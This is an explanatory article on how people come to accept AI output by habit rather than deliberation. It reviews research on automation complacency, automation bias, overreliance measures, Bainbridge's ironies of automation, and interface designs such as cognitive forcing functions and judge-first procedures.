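# Deliberative and Habitual Use of AI: Designing Human-Machine Teams That Keep People Thinking

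## What deliberative use of AI means

Deliberative use of AI means weighing the system's output on its merits before accepting or rejecting it. Habitual use means accepting or dismissing the output by routine, without examining the case at hand. The worry that habitual use crowds out deliberative use is older than AI. By the early 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about it in connection with autopilots and control systems for chemical plants. Language models have since brought the problem to offices, clinics and software teams, and designers disagree about how to solve it.

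Suppose a developer is using a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Before the agent runs a command, the developer sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action. After approving forty-nine harmless commands, the developer presses the key to approve the fiftieth, and the work continues.

Usage figures suggest that many such approvals involve little thought. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company also had paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing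 for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had none of their own code at risk, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers who do. Still, one would expect such a decline from habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt or warning.

The fiftieth approval is a judgment only if the developer reads the command and knows enough to tell what it would do. The answer must also depend on what the developer read, so that the developer would have refused a harmful command in the same place. This last condition is the hardest to observe because no harmful command appears on an ordinary day.

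### Teams, complacency and bias

The developer and the agent form a human-machine team, in which people and automated systems share a task and depend on each other's work to complete it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review with military teams in mind, holds that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members, and that the word "teammate" does not imply that the system is humanlike or that people give up control. The review's preferred comparison is a person working with an animal. In the coding team, the agent writes and runs the commands, while the developer sets the goal and refuses commands that should not run. If the developer stops refusing them, the team loses that check on the agent, though both members still appear to be working.

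People can stop using AI deliberatively through automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency therefore seems to be more a way of rationing attention, often a sensible one, than a form of laziness.

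Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a developer approves a command that the agent describes as clearing temporary files, although the path on the screen leads to the customer database. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, nobody looks at a line of code that exposes a password because the security scanner shows no warning.

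### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Accepting an AI's recommendation is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse"; most researchers now say "overreliance" and "underreliance". Suppose two reviewers, Ada and Ben, see the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI system, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

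| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right (80 cases)** | Appropriate reliance: Ada 80, Ben 70 | Underreliance: Ada 0, Ben 10 |
| **AI is wrong (20 cases)** | Overreliance: Ada 8, Ben 18 | Appropriate reliance: Ada 12, Ben 2 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. Ada accepted 8 of 20 (40%) and Ben accepted 18 (90%). The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that a person rejects. Ada rejected none of 80 and Ben rejected 10 (12.5%). Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which Ada did in 92 cases and Ben in 72. Ben's scrutiny lowered his total, since accepting every recommendation unread would have given him 80.

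Yet both reviewers agreed with the AI 88 times. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because it counts every acceptance, whether or not the advice was right. Ben accepts right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, so an observer can't judge the advice by whether he accepts it. The share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the AI's has the same flaw.

Even the overall share of appropriate reliance can mislead when the AI is usually right. If 99 of 100 recommendations are right, a person who accepts them all scores 99% on appropriate reliance but has an overreliance rate of 100%, because they accepted the one that was wrong. The approval prompts have the same problem, since most commands are safe and a 97% approval rate is compatible with careful reading. The planted command is a better test, because a 5% refusal rate late in a session means a 95% overreliance rate.

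How much people say they trust a system is also a poor guide to whether they use it deliberatively. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce workload. A clerk with a queue may accept advice from software they distrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them.

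The four-outcome table has a gap of its own. It cannot separate a reviewer who followed the AI from one who had already reached the same answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 dealt with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Two further rates become possible, and both look only at cases where the person and the AI started apart:

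- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. If there are 20 of these and the person switches to the right answer in 15, the rate is 75%.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. If there are 10 and the person holds firm in 4, the rate is 40%.

These rates come closer to showing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but measuring them changes people's behaviour. Participants must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which is itself a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes the user think before proceeding. The results may therefore overstate how well people judge advice in their normal work if they see the AI's answer first.

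All of these measures also assume that advice is either right or wrong. A drafted contract or a long piece of code can be partly right, and career advice may have no agreed answer. People also edit such output, whereas an experiment would have them accept or reject it. Raees and Papangelis call the measurement of reliance on generative AI highly underexplored. Most of the precise figures in this field therefore come from simpler tasks, mostly done by participants who were not experts in them.

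These rates also don't measure deliberation directly. A developer who approves a safe command without reading it falls in the same cell as one who studied it for a minute. The difference between them appears only over many cases, including some where the command is unsafe.

### Fast thinking, slow thinking and skill

Psychologists often explain unthinking approval with dual-process theory. Evans's *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning* describes one kind of thinking as fast, automatic and high in capacity, and another as slow, controlled and low in capacity. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer a model in which fast thinking supplies a default response that stands unless slow thinking intervenes, though some theorists hold that the two run in parallel. In the model they prefer, the fiftieth "yes" is the default response, and deliberation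 has to interrupt it, but slow thinking has too little capacity to do that every time.

*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the theory, argued that this default-and-interruption model ends up close to the single-process theory it was meant to oppose. The dispute matters little to a designer, since effort is scarce under either theory. It matters more that slow thinking does not guarantee a right answer. People use some of it to find reasons for the answer that came to them first, and a forced pause may only give them a better excuse for approving.

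Habit is often efficient because finding out whether an AI output is correct takes time and effort. If one command in a thousand is harmful and reading each takes thirty seconds, a developer spends more than eight hours reading for every harmful command found. That time is worth spending to stop a command that would erase a company's records, but not one that would erase a scratch file.

Expertise also consists partly of fast responses. An experienced developer may stop at a deletion command aimed at the wrong folder before being able to say what is wrong with it. This takes nearly no effort, but it still passes the test set for the fiftieth approval, because the developer would have responded differently to a different command. Use is habitual when the details of the case make no difference to the response, and an expert can take in those details at a glance.

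How far to trust such a glance depends on how the person learned to make it. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one known for cataloguing errors of intuition and the other for studying skilled professionals, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition should be judged by whether the environment is predictable enough and whether the person has had a real chance to learn its regularities. Clicking through approval prompts offers little such chance. Dangerous commands are rare and their damage may surface days later, so fifty harmless approvals mostly teach a developer that approving is harmless. A developer with good instincts about commands probably got them by writing commands.

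### Bainbridge's ironies

That last point is close to the main argument of the best-known paper on the subject, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with whatever the designers did not know how to automate, which in practice meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

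People do the first of these badly. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can keep watch for only about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers had tried making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." An approval prompt is more like the log than the quiet display, because it requires a response every time, and people can come to give that response without thinking.

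Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task." A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only ask whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgment was too weak for the job in the first place, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

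Taking over is no easier, because manual skill and working knowledge fade without use, and an emergency requires more of both than an ordinary shift does. The operator also doesn't have an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. People who ran processes by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The final irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

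Later researchers called the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. The most likely cause was the shift from working things out to passively receiving information, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extends Bainbridge's warnings to AI and adds new ones, including that users have difficulty seeing an AI system's limits.

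The parallel with office AI is imperfect. Bainbridge's operators faced a process that would not wait, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when time is not pressing. An approval prompt does wait, so the developer could take ten minutes over the fiftieth command. The machine's speed therefore cannot fully explain the reflexive "yes". Much of it must come from the dullness of the task and the pull of other work, both of which a designer can change.

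### Five views on design

Some designers would add friction, meaning any deliberate delay, question or extra step that makes people think first. Cognitive forcing functions are one example. Others would make checking easy enough that busy people actually do it. A more radical proposal is for the AI to question the user instead of answering, so that the user still does the reasoning. Advocates of team design want to plan the roles of person and machine together, deciding who does what and what information each needs about the other's work before designing the interface. Others would fully automate routine decisions and save human attention for the few that matter. Anthropic did roughly this when it replaced most of its approval prompts with an automated check.

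## The evidence that people stop checking

All five views start from the observation that people who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Psychologists first measured this in the 1990s, with NASA's support, by putting people in front of simulated cockpits.

### Cockpit simulations

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the simulation for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's detection rate was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at catching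 the system's failures than those in the alternating group. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the detection rate was constant or alternating.

These people had other tasks competing for their attention, and the system's steady behaviour gave them no new reason to check it. This is awkward for designers, because engineers usually aim for steady behaviour.

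*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same research, gives fuller figures. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

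Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although the instruments that contradicted the aid were on the same screen.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. They made about eleven more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The aid is therefore beneficial overall if every event matters equally. It becomes harmful overall once an error on those twelve is a little under twice as serious as an ordinary error, and in a real cockpit some errors are far more serious than that.

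The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The students who used the aid scored only slightly higher.

The students put the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was 94% on both announcements and instructions, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

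Skitka ran a similar task with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

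Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Given Skitka's result, that is slightly too strong if "prevent" means "reduce". More important for design, the review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome complacency. An employer therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the checking to its most experienced people.

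### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

These experiments gave people a trustworthy instrument to check against, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested that situation with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

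In the first of the three experiments, 359 participants each answered seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The second experiment had 485 people and gave about half of them a 30-second limit per puzzle. The third had 450 people. It gave about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The data cover 1,372 people, including those in a small online replication of the first experiment.

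| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the last two columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, so the gap between them is wider than it would be if everyone were included. The other rows include people who had the chat window but never used it.

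The time limit lowered accuracy in every condition, partly because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. It did not reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong. Rushed people with a correct assistant still did much better than unhurried people without one. A person in a hurry can therefore gain a lot from an assistant but has little time to check whether it is right.

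Pay and feedback had a larger effect. People who received them rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. General suspicion of the assistant would have made them reject more right advice too, so their reliance had become more appropriate. But when the assistant was wrong, they scored about 19 points lower than people with the same pay and feedback scored on a puzzle without an assistant.

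Shaw and Nave combined the pay with the feedback, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. This matters because feedback is much harder to supply at work. An employer can reward accuracy, but if a program could immediately mark every answer right or wrong, a person wouldn't need to check them.

The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with access to the assistant and 65% among people without, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were still more likely to be correct, but a user who checks only when in doubt will miss many of the errors.

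People who said they trusted AI were more likely to open the chat and more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the pooled data, stated trust was more strongly linked to deference than either fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or need for cognition (a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). People who scored higher on either of those traits were better at resisting wrong answers. In the first experiment, though, need for cognition seemed to help mostly by making people less likely to open the chat. It did not reliably predict whether they followed wrong advice once they had asked for it.

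### What "cognitive surrender" adds

Shaw and Nave describe AI as a third system of reasoning, after fast and slow thinking, that sits outside the head. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. Offloading, by contrast, means deliberately handing over a step while still thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

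Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting errors. Cognitive surrender describes how a person reached an answer, so it also covers accepting a correct answer without examining it, and in that respect it is close to habitual use. The new claim is that people may stop noticing whose judgment they are acting on. The rise in confidence is the best evidence for this in these experiments.

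The evidence for the rest of the idea is less direct. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted each of these cases as a surrender. But this is an ordinary error of commission, and the person may have thought hard and still got the answer wrong. The assistant's wrong answers were also the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake without any help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% in the first experiment is a better measure of the damage.

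Recording what people do on screen gives somewhat more direct evidence of how they are thinking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers. People who let more of it into their final work tended to skip reading the task first and to copy whole sections at once, while those who let in less of it read the task carefully before starting and edited what they pasted.

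In one pattern, heavy reliers hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the answer anyway. This fits badly with the idea of surrender, because they were still thinking but took their doubts to the same chatbot that had given the false answer. Because Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot to finish, their study is more informative about what overreliance looks like than about how common it is.

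### Whether deferring is a mistake

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Their own results support this. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. Even with an assistant that was wrong on about half of the puzzles, people were slightly more accurate on average than people working alone. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, access to an assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

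That benefit disappeared when people tried hard. With pay and feedback, participants got 63% of the puzzles right with the assistant and 64% without it. However, a real chatbot gets far more than half of such puzzles right, and Shaw and Nave had hidden the instructions that made theirs fail. Participants who trusted it may have been reasoning sensibly from their experience with other chatbots.

Deferring can therefore be a good policy overall and still be a mistake in a particular case. The mistake is clearest where checking would have been easy. Skitka's students only had to look at another part of the screen. Someone who reads that the ball costs ten cents can work out in a few seconds that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

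The right measure also depends on why the person is there. Average accuracy suits a company that wants as many right answers as possible, and deference to a good system often raises it. But if the person is employed to catch the system's errors, the company should look only at cases where the system is wrong, because someone who defers by routine is little use in those cases even when average accuracy is high.

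### Radiologists and physicians

Students solving puzzles for small sums might be careless in ways that professionals are not. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

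| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that watched only those cases would see little difference between its newest and most senior readers. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that expertise does not remove the bias, though here it clearly reduced it.

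The percentages should not be applied to hospitals. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later set, which would be a high error rate for a clinical product, and choosing the wrong category does not always mean missing a cancer. The comparison within each group is more reliable, because the same radiologists read the cases with correct suggestions and those with wrong ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites similar evidence from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy well below what the professionals achieved without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is the main premise of the argument for making checking easier.

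There is some counter-evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To look for signs that doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to tell notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

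That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a serious error, because the comparison covers ordinary notes rather than cases with known mistakes.

### What workers report

In laboratory studies, researchers create the errors that they count. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) took a broader look at office work in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 59% of them.

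Lee and colleagues found that workers who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. Many workers described checking the output, including 114 who compared it with outside sources and 125 who tested it against objective criteria, such as whether code ran without errors. Workers' reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that checking was outside their job, and too little knowledge of the subject to improve the answer. The researchers also found that effort was moving from doing the task to overseeing it, which is roughly the change that Bainbridge described in control rooms.

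Lee and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own thinking, and they acknowledge that people find critical thinking hard to observe in themselves. They gave participants examples and asked instead about actions that would show it. The examples made the question clearer but may also have reminded people of checks they seldom make. Self-reporting is a more serious problem for studying habitual use, because people who accept an answer by routine have little to remember about it and can't report an error they never noticed.

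The survey also cannot establish whether confidence in AI makes people careless or whether people rightly think less about routine tasks that AI does well. Lee and colleagues did not score the workers' output, so their 59% figure does not show how often, if at all, the workers relied too much on AI.

### What people do in ordinary conversations

Usage records don't depend on memory, and they are more encouraging. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI did most of the work on its own in 18%. That second share was 59% for making slide decks but only about 5% for personal medical guidance.

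Few of these people resembled the developer who approves the fiftieth command without reading it. They also did more with the output when the stakes were higher. They used it unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones, which ran nearly twice as long. When something went wrong, such as a misunderstanding or a factual error, users tried to fix it 79% of the time.

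The trend changes when the stakes are highest, however. People substantially reworked the output in 52% of these conversations, compared with 60% of those where the stakes were consequential but not extreme. They more often asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues suggest that people may be scrutinising the answer closely before relying on it, or that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. It is hard to tell which without knowing whether the answers were right.

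The same gap limits the headline figure, because someone can lead a conversation without checking what it produces. A small-business owner can direct every clause of a contract, ask for three redrafts, and never look up the law it cites. That conversation would count as human-led and heavily reworked. Conversely, Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have judged it carefully first. Because nobody planted errors in these conversations or scored the answers, the records can't yield an overreliance rate, and they don't contradict the experiments that measure one.

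The labels deserve some caution because an AI model assigned them and, for privacy, the researchers saw only grouped results. They had refined the model's instructions on samples of ten conversations per category, taken from a different chatbot dataset, until its labels matched their own. That is a small test for a corpus this large, but only a large labelling error would turn a 72% majority into a minority.

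Shao and colleagues' data cover only the consumer chatbot, not Claude Code or Anthropic's other agent products. Chat users usually have to read an answer to do anything with it, and they can object after each reply. In the agent products, work can continue after a single keypress, and in Anthropic's own tests, users' attention to approval prompts fell over a session.

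## The case for making people think first

Designers who hold this view argue that giving users more information about an AI's answer does little good unless something makes them engage with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the founding experiment for this view in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people seldom judge each recommendation on its merits, because that takes effort every time, and instead decide whether to follow the AI's advice based on their overall opinion of the AI.

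This would explain a disappointing result in explainable AI, which gives reasons for a system's recommendations so that users can spot the poorly founded ones. In earlier experiments, people who saw explanations still followed wrong advice and made worse decisions than they would have made alone. In some of those experiments, users seemed to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent. If so, a fuller explanation could make overreliance worse.

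Evidence is mixed on whether paying people to be accurate makes them engage. Pay helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but it was combined with feedback that few workplaces can supply. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In one of its experiments, advice cut the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not reliably change this effect.

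### From the clinic to the interface

Advocates of forced thinking want to intervene at the moment of decision, an idea they took from medicine. Research cited by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that wrong diagnoses very often come from bias or from putting information together badly, rather than from lack of knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, but doctors then have to remember the lesson at the bedside. The alternative is a cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor stops to reconsider, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative diagnosis. For example, a doctor who has put a patient's chest pain down to indigestion might have to rule out a heart attack before sending the patient home.

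Buçinca and colleagues report that making people think first improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching did. That fits Skitka's finding that telling students to verify the computer's instructions made no difference.

The designer of an AI interface can also hold back the AI's answer until the user has had a chance to think. Hospitals can't do this with a doctor's tempting first answer, because the doctor has already thought of it by the time the checklist comes out.

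### How the designs work

Suppose a loan officer uses an AI system that recommends approving or refusing each application. In the answer-first design, the officer decides before seeing the recommendation and may then revise the decision. Many experiments that measure reliance use this design, which researchers call the judge-advisor procedure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice, and could continue only after identifying the features the AI had highlighted.

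Answering first should protect the officer from anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. It may also make the officer curious about a disagreement, because an officer who has already written "approve" has a reason to find out why the system's answer is "refuse".

A gentler design shows the recommendation only when the officer presses a button. People who ask for advice may read it more attentively. They may also resent it less, since unrequested advice that contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance. A third design delays the recommendation, and the officer may use the wait to form a guess and later test the AI's reasons against it.

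Designers can also show the recommendation immediately but give only part of the explanation, so that the officer has to work out the rest. Or they can require the officer to explain why the recommendation is sound or what assumptions it depends on. Some programming courses similarly require learners to explain AI-generated code before they may use it.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing, as designers have practised it, still explains only the machine's choice. Withholding a recommendation pushes the officer to consider other options but doesn't help the officer weigh them. If the system recommends refusal, the officer sees the case for refusing and must work out the case for approval without help.

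### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They picked each ingredient from a list of about ten, so random guessing would identify the right one to remove about 10% of the time and the right pair about 1% of the time.

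The AI was a simulation that recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was a low-carbohydrate food. For example, in a meal of chicken, rice and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

The experiment had six conditions, and each participant tried two designs. The AI's suggestions were wrong for three of every twelve scored meals. One condition had no AI. Two showed the suggestion immediately, with the ingredients the AI had recognised and the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four replacements. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation, but one showed the suggestion only when the participant clicked a button, one asked for an answer first and then allowed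 a revision, and one displayed a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Removed some other wrong ingredient | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Got both the ingredient and its replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

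Forcing people to think first more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient and cut overreliance by a quarter. People with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. On the stricter test, which also required the right replacement, accuracy rose, but the fall in overreliance was not statistically significant.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports the general approach more than any one design. Forcing also did not raise accuracy across all meals, counting those with right and wrong suggestions together (57% against 56%), which matters in judging whether it is worth its drawbacks.

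Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the averages suggest the dislike was mild. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 compared with 3.78. Neither difference was significant. People found the task no harder with forcing, but they did rate the forcing designs as more complex.

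The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. When the AI was wrong, higher trust and preference were associated with worse performance, and greater perceived difficulty was associated with finding the right ingredient more often. But a person who distrusts the AI will probably catch more of its errors under any design, so the correlation doesn't show that forcing people to think works by being unpleasant.

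The researchers also split participants at the median on need for cognition and concluded that forcing mainly helped the high scorers. The gap looks smaller in their detailed results. When the AI was wrong, low scorers found the right ingredient 9% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, almost the same gain as high scorers, who went from 8% to 29%. Overreliance fell by about a quarter in both groups, from 50% to 37% among low scorers and from 77% to 57% among high scorers, though only the high scorers' fall was statistically significant.

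The groups differed on the stricter test, which required getting both ingredients right. With forcing, the success rate of people high in need for cognition rose from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The high group also liked forcing less and trusted the AI less under it, while the low group rated the two kinds of design about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people low in need for cognition might accept stricter interventions and gain more from them.

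### Judging before seeing the advice

Public agencies commonly show officials an AI's assessment before they make their own. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and officials then confirm or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, and tests whether asking people to judge first would help.

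In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the other half judged it afterwards. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first agreed with the testimony, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

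The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and chose whether to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy dropped to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. At least 17 of the 74 people in the judge-first group must have abandoned a correct judgment. But only 25 of the 150 people across both groups accepted the AI's assessment, while 67 settled on "medium", although the testimony pointed clearly one way.

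A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave the same result on a finer scale, the probability of guilt out of 100. When testimony suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the AI's view. Once both groups had seen the AI's assessments, they did about equally well on the three cases it got wrong, with 31% and 30% judging all three correctly.

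These experiments clearly show that wrong advice damages judgment. They provide much weaker evidence that answering first solves the problem, because the final decision is what matters in a courtroom or clinic. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and a human auditor or committee should settle disagreements. This would protect the first judgment by having someone else decide whether to revise it, but it would require employing another person.

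Experts also move towards advice after forming their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts' AI-assisted estimates were on average about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so would improve their own, and they moved further under time pressure.

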